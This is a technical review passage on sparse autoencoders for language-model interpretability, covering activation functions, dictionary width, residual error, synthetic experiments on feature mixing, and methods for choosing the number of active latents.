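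The L1 penalty makes the encoder's task harder when directions overlap. Suppose two directions have an overlap of 0.95. Moving the activation from one to the other covers a distance of 0.32, but the best code changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41 (ignoring shrinkage). Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that a single layer cannot follow such abrupt changes well, and that this instability causes dead latents. They add a penalty on squared latent values, which makes the best code change more smoothly, and they lower the L1 penalty for latents that are often active.

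On synthetic data with strongly overlapping directions, about 41% of their latents died, compared with over 95% in a TopK SAE. But they trained the TopK SAE without its usual loss for reviving dead latents, and they describe their reconstruction as competitive, not better. Their method may therefore be more useful for keeping latents alive than for reducing reconstruction error at a given sparsity.

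### Training the activation function

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK are fixed rules for turning encoder readings into latent values. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, train this rule along with the rest of the SAE. If h is the encoder's reading, the latent value is

z = C₂ × max(0, P(h/C₁) / Q(h/C₁)),

where P and Q are polynomials of degree 9 and 8, and C₁ and C₂ are scales. The form of Q keeps it at 1 or above, so the fraction never divides by zero. All latents share the same function, which adds only 20 numbers to the SAE: ten coefficients in P, eight in Q and the two scales.

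The function is ReLU when P(t) = t, Q(t) = 1 and both scales are 1, so the best rational SAE at a given average L0 is at least as good as the best ReLU SAE.

The proofs for JumpReLU and TopK need further assumptions. The main one is that the errors left after the best overall rescaling still depend on the size of the reading. Suppose latents that read 2 should average 2.3, and latents that read 5 should average 4.8. A curved function can correct both readings, whereas a single scale factor would raise both or lower both. Under these assumptions, Yin and colleagues prove that some rational SAE with the same decoder and an average of k active latents has a squared error lower than JumpReLU's by almost gk, and lower than TopK's by almost gk − c√k. Here g and c depend on the data, and the term c√k allows for the error added by replacing TopK's selection with a threshold. How strongly the errors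 depend on the reading can only be found by experiment.

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned published SAEs on 20.5 million tokens while holding L0 close to its original value. A control run froze the activation function and fine-tuned everything else. The table gives the errors, multiplied by 100, for SAEs with 4,096 latents at layer 8 of Pythia-160m.

| Original SAE | L0 | Original error | Function frozen | Function trained |
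|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

Training the activation function removed a third of the ReLU SAE's error. The learned function had a smooth jump near zero, much like JumpReLU's. A control that kept the function frozen improved little, even though it trained towards a target L0 instead of using an L1 penalty. Part of the problem therefore seems to be ReLU itself, which can remove interference only by lowering the true values too. However, the control trained for only about 4% as long as the original run, and might have improved more with longer training.

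The gains over JumpReLU and TopK were much smaller. The rational version of the JumpReLU SAE also used 157 latents instead of 155, which may explain some of its gain. The frozen control for TopK replaces the fixed k with a threshold, so the number of active latents can vary, yet the error fell by less than 1%. That agrees with the small gains from BatchTopK, although fine-tuning alone could have had the same effect.

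Yin and colleagues report larger gains elsewhere, including 75% for a ReLU SAE and 13% for a TopK SAE on the same language model. But those SAEs had L0s of 501 and 640, and the activations have only 768 dimensions. At an L0 of about 20, the gain over TopK was 0.6%. On GPT-2, the error of a TopK SAE fell by 9% at a more useful L0 of 32. The frozen control covered only Pythia-160m, so some of the GPT-2 gain may come from the additional training.

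### Wider dictionaries

Gao and colleagues fitted their formula for GPT-4 to SAEs of different widths as well as different values of k. For n latents in the dictionary and k active latents, the normalised error is

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

With n = 32,768 and k = 32, ln n is 10.40 and ln k is 3.47. The first exponent is −1.29 and the second is −1.61, so the error is 0.276 + 0.199 = 0.475.

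Only the first term depends on the width. At k = 32 it falls in proportion to n^−0.16, and at k = 512 in proportion to n^−0.28, so a wider dictionary helps more when more latents are active.

| Width | k = 32 | k = 128 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.475 | 0.393 | 0.326 |
| 65,536 | 0.445 | 0.362 | 0.296 |
| 131,072 | 0.419 | 0.336 | 0.272 |
| Second term alone | 0.199 | 0.177 | 0.157 |

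Doubling the width at k = 32 removes 6% of the error, while doubling k removes 9%. For an SAE with 32,768 latents, raising k from 32 to about 51 would reduce the error as much as doubling the width.

A wider dictionary has drawbacks that L0 does not measure. Doubling the width means each active latent takes one more bit to identify, and Gao and colleagues say that comparing errors across widths is unfair for this kind of reason. The number of tokens needed to finish training also grows roughly as n^0.65 on GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. The extra latents help only if they stay alive. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in some of Gao and colleagues' tests, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with countermeasures.

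The second term is the irreducible error, which the formula holds constant at any dictionary width. Including it made the formula fit much better. It describes the error that the trend at ordinary widths seems to approach, though it isn't a true limit, because an infinitely wide SAE would have no error. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that sparse directions capture poorly.

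### Error that extra width leaves behind

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what this remaining error consists of, using published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For each SAE, they fitted the linear map that best predicts the error vector x − x̂ from the activation x, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on 97,000 others. The part of the error that the map predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error.

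A direction missing from the dictionary leaves an error that a linear map can predict perfectly from the activation. For example, if the dictionary contains only the first of two axes, an activation (x₁, x₂) leaves the error (0, x₂). The encoder can also cause errors that are not linear. In the example with three directions, the error is zero when either of the first two features is active alone. A linear map that predicts both of these errors correctly must also predict zero error when the two features are active together, but the actual error is then half the activation.

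The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error across the SAEs, typically about half. This share fell as SAEs became wider or less sparse. Engels and colleagues checked that the map was not mostly undoing shrinkage. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70 to 95% of its variance explained. Wider SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as narrower ones.

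At a fixed L0, in middle layers of both Gemma 2 models, widening the dictionary left the size of the nonlinear error about the same. Nearly all the improvement came from the linear error. Engels and colleagues extrapolate that the nonlinear error would remain at any width, along with a smaller amount of linear error. The nonlinear error also seems different in kind. New SAEs trained on it reconstructed their target less well than SAEs trained on the linear error did, and their latents were harder to interpret. The nonlinear error still raised the language model's loss in proportion to its size.

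The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, so their number of active latents already varies, and a fixed k cannot explain their nonlinear error. The encoder does not seem to be the main cause either. When Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, the reconstructions improved, but the nonlinear error fell only slightly. This does not rule out a larger benefit from training with better codes, because gradient pursuit is an approximate search and the dictionaries had been trained with the ordinary encoder. Predicting the error from the output of SAEs at earlier layers reduced the nonlinear error more than gradient pursuit did, so at least some of that error is structured rather than noise.

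Some of the nonlinear error may result from sparsity itself. If a latent has a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.4 goes entirely into the error but a value of 3 does not. No linear map can reproduce this cutoff, so features in the dictionary that the SAE leaves out to keep L0 low would add to the nonlinear error. This fits the finding that the nonlinear error falls as L0 rises. Gao and colleagues' irreducible term also falls as k rises, so both kinds of error depend on the number of active latents, even though they persist as the dictionary grows.

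### How these effects compare with an adaptive count

Percentage reductions in error are hard to compare across language models. Doubling L0 from 32 to 64 cuts the error by 21% on GPT-2 but by only 9% on GPT-4, so a 5% reduction is equivalent to adding more active latents on GPT-4. A better common measure is the number of extra active latents the simpler SAE would need to reach the same error.

| Change | Language model | Extra active latents needed without it |
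|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK instead of TopK | GPT-2 | 11% |
| Hidden layer in the encoder | GPT-2 | about 55% |
| Dictionary twice as wide | GPT-4 | about 60% |
| Trained function instead of ReLU | Pythia-160m | about 100% |
| Gated SAE instead of L1 | Gemma-7B | about 125% |

The figure for the hidden layer is the least certain because it comes from single training runs, and the conversion uses the slope of the curve from TopK SAEs at a different layer. The figure for Gated SAEs compares SAEs at equal language-model loss, while the others compare them at equal reconstruction error, and a design can do better on one measure than on the other.

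These gains can't be added together, because the last two both come from replacing the older ReLU design, and an SAE that already uses TopK or JumpReLU has most of that benefit. For such an SAE, the remaining improvements are closer in size to the gain from an adaptive count. Training the activation function removed about 4% of a TopK SAE's error on Pythia-160m, similar to the share BatchTopK removed on GPT-2. Yin and colleagues did not combine the two methods, so it is unclear whether both correct the same errors. The adaptive count also takes much less computation than a wider dictionary or a larger encoder, since it only changes which latents the SAE keeps.

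The irreducible term does not fit in the table because adding latents lowers it so slowly. At k = 32, it makes up 42% of the error of a GPT-4 SAE with 32,768 latents. An adaptive count removed a far smaller share of the error on every language model tested. But Gao and colleagues fitted the term to TopK SAEs, so the 42% may include error caused by fixing k. Measuring that error would require a similar series of BatchTopK SAEs on the same model.

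## Experiments on synthetic data where the true features are known

Researchers can test whether lower reconstruction error brings latents closer to the true features by generating synthetic activations. They choose a direction for each feature, decide which features each input contains, and add up the directions of those features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this in *Sparse but Wrong* and found that an SAE with too few active latents reconstructs activations better with a wrong dictionary than with the right one.

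### Fifty features, eleven at a time

Their main model has 50 features with perpendicular directions in a space of 100 dimensions. The most common feature appears in 34.5% of inputs and the rarest in 5%, with strengths that vary a little around 1. A random correlation matrix makes some pairs of features appear together more often than chance, and other pairs less often. An input contains 11 features on average, so the true L0 is 11. (The listed probabilities add up to only 9.9, so the method that produces the correlations presumably makes features appear about a tenth more often than listed.)

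Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents at many values of L0. For comparison, they hand-built an SAE whose latents have exactly the right directions, and varied only the number of latents it could use.

At an L0 of 11, the trained SAE learned all 50 features. At an L0 of 5, its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the hand-built SAE, which uses the correct feature directions. The hand-built SAE has to omit about six of the eleven active features, and it omits the weakest, so each omission adds a little less than 1 to the squared error. The trained SAE reduced that error by 44% by abandoning the correct directions and mixing several features in every latent. At an L0 of 1, the trained latents bore almost no resemblance to the features, yet the error was again lower than the hand-built SAE's. On a trade-off curve, the hand-built SAE would therefore look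 worse than the trained one at any L0 below 11, even though its features are correct.

Setting L0 too high also caused feature mixing, though less of it. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct. The cause must differ from the one at low L0, because with 11 or more active latents the correct dictionary reconstructs almost perfectly and mixing can't improve on it. A likely explanation is that spare latents let wrong dictionaries reconstruct the data as well as the correct one. Take two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE whose latents have directions (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). When the second feature appears alone, the SAE can reconstruct it exactly, as 0.75 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (−0.6, 0.8). This takes two latents instead of one, which doesn't increase the error if the SAE has latents to spare.

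### Correlation decides what the latents mix

A smaller model shows the mixing more clearly. It has five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. One feature, the hub, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. BatchTopK controls only the average L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could set it to 1.8, just below the true value. They started this SAE from the correct dictionary, so any change during training came from the loss and not from a failure to find that dictionary.

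Training moved the SAE away from the correct dictionary. The latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the hub feature, but none of each other's features. When the correlation was −0.4, they picked up a negative component of the hub instead. An SAE trained at an L0 of 2 learned the features correctly in both cases. The mixing grew as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents were too distorted to measure. Allowing the feature directions to overlap slightly made the results noisier but didn't change the pattern.

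Negative components could be a particular problem in a language model, where most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

### Why minimising the error rewards mixing

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary does not minimise reconstruction error when L0 is too low. Their first theorem applies to two perpendicular features and an SAE with two latents, only one of which can be active on each input. The SAE has no biases and is tied, meaning that its encoder and decoder use the same directions.

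In their worked case, every feature has a strength of 1. The first feature appears alone in 40% of inputs, both appear together in another 40%, and neither appears in the rest. If the first latent points exactly along the first feature, it reconstructs that feature perfectly when it is alone and misses the second feature when both are present:

0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

Now tilt the latent towards the second feature, so that its direction is proportional to (0.6, 0.4). The error rises to 0.308 when the first feature is alone but falls to 0.077 when both are present:

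0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.154.

The tilted latent produces a small error in each situation, and squared error penalizes one large error more than two small ones.

The proof holds the second latent fixed on the second feature, which never appears alone in this case, so the second latent is never used. If training could move both latents, the best solution would keep the first on the first feature and point the second along the diagonal, giving zero error. An SAE with too few active latents can therefore either blur a latent across features or dedicate one to a combination of features.

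The second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features and any k. Start from the correct dictionary, and tilt latent i slightly towards feature j:

direction of latent i = (fᵢ + ε fⱼ) / √(1 + ε²).

The effect on an input depends on which latents TopK selects.

1. If latent i is inactive, the tilt has no effect.
2. If latent i is active and feature j is absent, the tilt adds an unwanted component, and the error rises in proportion to ε².
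3. If latents i and j are both active, the error also rises in proportion to ε².
4. If latent i is active and feature j is present but its latent didn't make the top k, the tilt supplies some of what is missing. The error is (mᵢε − mⱼ)² / (1 + ε²), where mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features.

At ε = 0, the slope of the error is zero in the first three cases and −2mᵢmⱼ in the fourth. The slope of the average error is therefore

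−2 × P × (average of mᵢmⱼ),

where P is the probability of the fourth case and the average covers those inputs. With strengths of 1 and ε = 0.01, the tilt saves about 0.02 in the fourth case and costs at most 0.0002 in the others. However rare the fourth case is, a small enough tilt lowers the average error. The correct dictionary is then not even a local minimum, so gradient descent moves away from it, as it did in the five-feature experiment.

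### Where the proof and the experiments disagree

The slope in the theorem is negative whenever some inputs contain more than k features, so the theorem predicts positive mixing whether or not the features are correlated. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the correlation to zero in the five-feature model and kept L0 at 1.8, they found no mixing. They also found that anti-correlated features mixed negatively. They attribute these results to correlation changing the sign of the average of mᵢmⱼ. That cannot be right, because both strengths are positive in every input included in the average.

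The more likely explanation is the decoder bias (the offset c), which the proof leaves out but the trained SAEs have. Suppose an SAE has a latent for feature 1 and none for feature 2, all strengths are 1, and the encoder responds only to feature 1. Along the direction of feature 2, the reconstruction can take only two values. One is the bias, when the latent is off, and the other is the bias plus the latent's own component, when it is on. Squared error is lowest when each value equals the average amount of feature 2 in the inputs concerned, so

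bias = P(2 present, given 1 absent)

component = P(2 present, given 1 present) − P(2 present, given 1 absent).

Without a bias, the component would be the probability that feature 2 is present given that feature 1 is, which is never negative. This is the mixing the theorem predicts. With a bias, the component is zero for independent features, positive for correlated ones and negative for anti-correlated ones.

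An earlier set of experiments closely fits this calculation. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two features and found that the latent mixed the two. They call this mixing feature hedging, because the latent covers part of a feature that has no latent of its own.

| Relation of the features | P(2), given 1 present | P(2), given 1 absent | Predicted component | Observed mixing |
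|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | none |
| 2 occurs only with 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | positive |
| Correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | positive |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | negative |

In the independent case, the learned bias contained feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, as predicted. When feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, the latent's feature 2 component was about a quarter the size of its main component. This is slightly more than predicted, probably because the trained encoder also responded to feature 2.

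A strong L1 penalty prevented the mixing between correlated features, because a latent that contains some of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 appears alone, which increases the penalty. The penalty did not help in the hierarchical or anti-correlated cases, where mixing does not make the latent fire more often. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it learned both correlated and anti-correlated features correctly.

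The same reasoning applies when every feature has a latent but L0 is too low. BatchTopK then leaves out features that fall below the batch's threshold. Whether a feature is left out depends almost entirely on its own strength, so if features are independent, the other latents' activations don't help predict what is missing, and mixing features into those latents does not reduce the error. This explanation also holds for tied SAEs. Tilting a latent in a tied SAE also changes what its encoder responds to, but that affects the error only in proportion to ε², too little to change the direction of the first small step.

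This account is a derivation that agrees with the reported results, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test it. One test would be to train the five-feature SAE at zero correlation without a decoder bias, which should produce positive mixing if the account is correct.

### What follows for a fixed k

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their theorems as covering an L0 below the true L0, but the proofs use a limit on each input rather than on the average. Suppose two features each appear alone in 10% of inputs and together in another 10%. The average is 0.4 features per input, which is below k = 1, but the 10% of inputs that contain both features are enough to make the correct dictionary unstable under the theorem's assumptions.

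So setting k to the true average number of active features does not protect a TopK SAE from mixing correlated features. If the five features are independent, 32% of inputs contain three or more of them. With k fixed at 2, an SAE with the correct dictionary would omit 0.41 features per input on average. A BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 1.8 omits only 0.2, which was enough to cause visible mixing between correlated features. At an L0 of 2, BatchTopK omits almost nothing, because it can use one latent on inputs with one feature and three on inputs with three. In the fifty-feature model, a fixed k of 11 would omit roughly a tenth of the features.

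The decoder bias should not fully compensate for these omissions, because TopK allows only k active latents per input. When latent i is active, it fills one of the k places, so another feature that is present is more likely to be omitted. For five independent features of nearly equal strength and k = 2, a given feature is present but omitted in 8% of all inputs, and in 13% of those where latent i is active. By this calculation, a small positive component would still lower the error after the bias has adjusted. A TopK SAE should therefore mix even independent features slightly, unlike the BatchTopK SAE in the five-feature experiment.

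Inputs with fewer than k features have the opposite problem, because their spare latents let the autoencoder learn the wrong dictionaries described earlier. Letting the number of active latents vary by input, with its average set to the true average number of features, avoids both problems if a threshold can separate present features from absent ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not train TopK SAEs on language models. They expect their results to apply to them because TopK and BatchTopK are similar, but the argument above suggests that TopK would do worse at the same L0. The direct evidence from other synthetic data is mixed.

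*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports a case where a fixed k works well. In its 32-feature toy network, the stated sparsity of 0.95 implies about 1.6 active features per input. The study counts a feature as recovered if some latent has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. In all three runs at k = 4, TopK recovered all 22 features that the network represented well, while an L1 SAE with a similar L0 recovered 77%. This does not contradict the theorem, because only about 2% of inputs would contain more than four active features. At k = 13, far above the true number of active features, TopK recovered 11% of the features, although its mean squared error was only 0.0003.

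The results in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) are harder to reconcile with an advantage for adaptive counts. The data contain 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active. When all features were equally common, TopK with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 recovered them almost perfectly. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. When some features were more common than others, every design learned only the most common ones, and TopK again did best.

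If the number of active features varies as it would for independent features, about 44% of inputs have more than 20 active features. A fixed k did little visible harm here, and the mixing argument can explain why. Each feature appears in only 0.6% of inputs, so any particular pair almost never appears together, and tilting a latent towards any one other feature would barely improve reconstruction.

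The argument does not explain why the adaptive designs failed. A shared threshold may work badly on these data because the directions overlap so much. If all strengths are 1 and the encoder measures along the true directions, interference would have a standard deviation of about 0.45, and only about a third of the 20 largest readings would belong to features that are present. In the fifty-feature model, the directions are perpendicular and the readings are exact. The two studies therefore test adaptive counts under opposite conditions, and neither compares TopK with BatchTopK on features that are both correlated and easy to tell apart. Training TopK on the fifty-feature model at k = 11 would provide that comparison.

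### Reaching the true L0 during training

An SAE that starts training with too low an L0 may not recover when the L0 is later corrected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs on the fifty-feature model, one starting at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2. They moved each L0 steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, then held it there for another 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

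They suggest that a low L0 traps the SAE in a local minimum. Training at a low L0 pushes the latents to become mixtures of features, while an L0 that is too high creates no such pressure. The result supports starting with a high L0, but 5,000 steps at the correct L0 may have been too few for the SAE that started low to recover. A longer run would show whether it was trapped or improving slowly.

JumpReLU SAEs often reached the true L0 without having it set as a target. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of the penalty coefficient λ. The rule of equal marginal gains may explain this. In their model, activating a latent for a feature that is present reduces the squared error by about 1, while activating one for an absent feature does not reduce it. Any penalty per latent well between 0 and 1 therefore keeps the first kind of latent and removes the second.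 The match is only approximate because their penalty is a smooth substitute for L0. A language model whose features range continuously from strong to barely present would have no such gap, and L0 would keep drifting as λ changed.

The true L0 also depends on the width of the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the same 50 features. An SAE this narrow performs best when it learns the 25 most common features, which account for 7.6 of the 11 features in an average input. Latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6 and worse when L0 was much lower or higher. Even at 7.6, they contained parts of the features that had no latent, as the work on hedging predicts. Setting L0 to its true value therefore removes one cause of mixing, but a dictionary that is too narrow still causes some.

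### A larger and less tidy model

A set of fifty perpendicular features is very different from a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a more demanding test in *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. The feature directions overlap, some features are far more common than others, and most belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can appear only with its parent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0s from 15 to 45, using five seeds for each setting.

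Each SAE is scored by treating its latents as detectors for the features closest to them. Precision is the share of a latent's activations where its feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects, and F1 combines the two into one score, where 1 is perfect. No SAE had an F1 above about 0.88 at any L0. Raising L0 improved recall but worsened precision, so no value of L0 made the latents correct. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974, which shows that the activations contain information that the SAEs fail to extract.

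Low reconstruction error again did not reliably indicate correct features. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 and the closest match to the true directions, despite explaining relatively little variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, whose encoder selects latents in much the same way as orthogonal matching pursuit, explained the most variance but did poorly on both F1 and the match to the true directions.

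Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, between 256 and 1,536 while keeping L0 at 25. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and most designs explained less variance. The Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, but their latents matched the features less well. Their flexible encoder seems to use chance overlaps between directions to lower the error. A single linear layer does limit reconstruction, but this result is a serious objection to treating a better encoder as a clear improvement.

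BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost identically at L0s of 20 and 25, so a separate threshold for each latent brought no clear benefit at those values. The benchmark did not include TopK. Every SAE had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, so the results can't separate the effect of L0 from that of width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they believe that SAEs for language models are always too narrow, and they regard recovering clean features under that condition as the problem to solve.

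### Whether the trade-off is an illusion

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction misleading, and they have also made the stronger claim that it doesn't exist. They object to the convention of treating L0 as a free choice. That convention is clearly wrong in the fifty-feature model, where lowering L0 from 11 to 5 makes the features disappear from the dictionary, so the result is not a shorter description in terms of the same features.

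But the error still rises when L0 falls below 11. It goes from almost nothing to 4.88 for the hand-built SAE, and to 2.73 for the trained SAE. No dictionary could avoid some increase, because five active latents from a dictionary of fifty cannot exactly rebuild all the combinations of eleven features. The trade-off, in the sense of the monotonicity argument, therefore exists in their own data and ends at the true L0, as expected from that argument.

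Mixing also flattens the curve to the left of the true L0. Between L0s of 5 and 11, the correct dictionary's error falls by about 0.8 on average for each extra latent, and the trained SAEs' error by about 0.45. Training lowers the error most where L0 is too low, which makes the bend at the true L0 harder to see. Along with the averaging over inputs, this may be another reason why Cunningham and colleagues found no knee in the curves for a language model.

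Comparing SAEs on a trade-off curve would not always lead to rejecting a correct one. At L0s of 11 and above, the hand-built SAE reconstructs almost perfectly, so no other design could beat it by much. The comparison is misleading when every SAE in it has an L0 below the true value, and that value is unknown for a language model.

How far these results apply to language models depends on whether those models have a true L0. The synthetic models assume that every feature is a single direction and is either present or absent. In the fifty-feature model, the features present also have similar strengths, so they are easy to count. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made strengths vary much more in *SynthSAEBench*, F1 fell for every design because weak features became hard to distinguish from interference. Hierarchies make the count even less definite. A text about a golden retriever could contain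 one feature or three, depending on whether the language model represents the breed, dogs and animals separately.

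## Feature quality in language models at different sparsity levels

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so researchers cannot check an SAE's latents against the true features, as they can with synthetic data, and must use indirect tests. The best L0 varies from test to test, and SAEs with lower reconstruction error often score no better.

### Tests that do not need the true features

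Sparse probing tests whether a human-labelled concept, such as the language of a text, shows up in one latent or a few. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. For each task, it averages every latent's value over each text, picks the latent whose average differs most between "yes" and "no" texts, and trains a simple classifier on that latent alone. If a latent averages 1.8 on French texts and 0.1 on others, the classifier can recognise French easily. If the SAE has spread French over several latents, or mixed it with another feature, no single latent will work as well. When the classifier can use several latents, spreading lowers its accuracy less.

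Absorption can occur when one feature implies another. The word "snake" starts with S, so an SAE could activate one latent for words starting with S and another for "snake". It can instead activate only the "snake" latent if that latent also encodes the first letter. The reconstruction is just as good, but the latent for S now fails to activate on some words that start with S, for no apparent reason.

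Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption on first letters, because spelling gives the right answer for every word. They train a classifier on the model's activations to find the direction for "starts with S". Then they calculate how much of the SAE's reconstruction along that direction comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter:

absorption = A / (A + M).

Here M is the contribution of the main latents and A is the contribution of the others. If the main latents contribute 1 and the others 3 for a given word, the absorption for that word is 0.75. The SAE's score is the average absorption over all words that the classifier gets right.

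An automated explanation score measures how well a short description predicts when a latent is active. Karvonen and colleagues show GPT-4o-mini some texts that activate a latent and have it write a description. A language model then reads 14 other texts, four chosen because they activate the latent and ten chosen at random, and uses the description to predict which ones activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents. If none of the random texts activates the latent, answering "no" every time would score 71%.

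A latent can get a good explanation score without matching anything the model has learned. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could still get high scores. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs on a trained Pythia-1B scored only slightly higher than SAEs on an untrained copy. Sparse probing separated these two sets of SAEs much more clearly.

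Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that needs neither labels nor a language model as judge. It is the average overlap between decoder directions:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of different latents i and j,

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i. The idea is that with the wrong L0, many latents pick up parts of the same features, which makes their directions more alike. Suppose every latent has a feature of its own plus a share γᵢ of one common feature, and all these features are perpendicular. The cosine between latents i and j is then γᵢγⱼ. Without mixing it is 0, and with shares of 0.3 it is 0.09. Shares of 0.3 and −0.3 count the same, because the formula takes absolute values. On the synthetic data with fifty features, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

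c_dec is harder to interpret in language models. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b already have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017, so slight mixing of features would be hard to detect. The argument also assumes that true features are perpendicular. If related features, such as cats and dogs, have similar directions in the model, the correct dictionary will have some overlap too, and a different dictionary may have the lowest c_dec.

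### Probing scores peak near an L0 of 200

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. They used 500 million tokens per SAE and three seeds at each L0. They then compared c_dec with sparse probing on over 100 tasks.

The tasks come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite it as finding that classifiers built on SAE latents do worse than ordinary supervised ones, and that SAEs with a low L0 do worse than other SAEs. As in *SynthSAEBench*, then, the activations contain information that the latents lose or scatter.

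In both language models, probing worked best at an L0 of about 200. At lower L0s, probing scores fell and c_dec rose sharply. On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, much as on synthetic data, but on Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0s, with its lowest value somewhere in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore look for the elbow, the point just before c_dec starts to climb as L0 falls. The elbow matches the probing peak in both models, but finding it on a gentle curve takes some judgement, which is easier when one already knows where probing peaks.

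Because the minimum can be broad, they recommend c_dec for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong, especially one that is too low, and not for finding an exact optimum. They also note that it correlates imperfectly with probing results, particularly at high L0. They think it is most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where researchers may have no labelled tasks. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise c_dec. This worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models, partly because c_dec changes so little near the best L0.

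The peak in probing performance is also shallow. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the F1 scores of classifiers that used 16 latents differed by less than 0.1 across all the L0s tested. An L0 somewhat above or below 200 would probably lower the F1 score only slightly.

Most SAEs in use are sparser than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate of the best L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, which is 200 to 250. They found that most SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, had an L0 below 100. The comparison is loose because the public SAEs cover many models, layers and widths for which nobody has measured the best L0.

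If the public SAEs are too sparse, steering with them would suffer. Researchers steer a model by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to try to strengthen one concept. If the direction mixes several features, adding it strengthens all of them and may produce combinations that never occurred in training, such as a token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this explains some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, but they did not test it.

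### When one threshold does not suit every latent

An L0 that is right on average could still be wrong for individual latents. BatchTopK applies the same threshold to every latent, and there may be no threshold that suits them all. Suppose latent A has a value of 3 when its feature is present and up to 1 from interference when the feature is absent, while latent B has a value of 0.8 when its feature is present and up to 0.2 otherwise. A threshold above 1 always keeps B off. A threshold below 0.8 lets A fire on interference, and one between 0.8 and 1 causes both errors. Separate thresholds of 2 for A and 0.5 for B would solve the problem. Lowering A's encoder bias instead would also shrink its value when its feature is present.

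Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of this problem at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. They took BatchTopK SAEs with L0s of 10, 200, 750 and 2,000 and projected training activations onto every decoder direction. The projections should be near zero on most inputs if a latent matches a single feature, but more often strongly positive or negative if it mixes several. They spread widely around zero at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and much less at 200. The spread was narrowest at 750, but there was also a separate hump of values above 10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents were cleaner at 750 while others mixed features, so that L0 was too low for some and too high for others.

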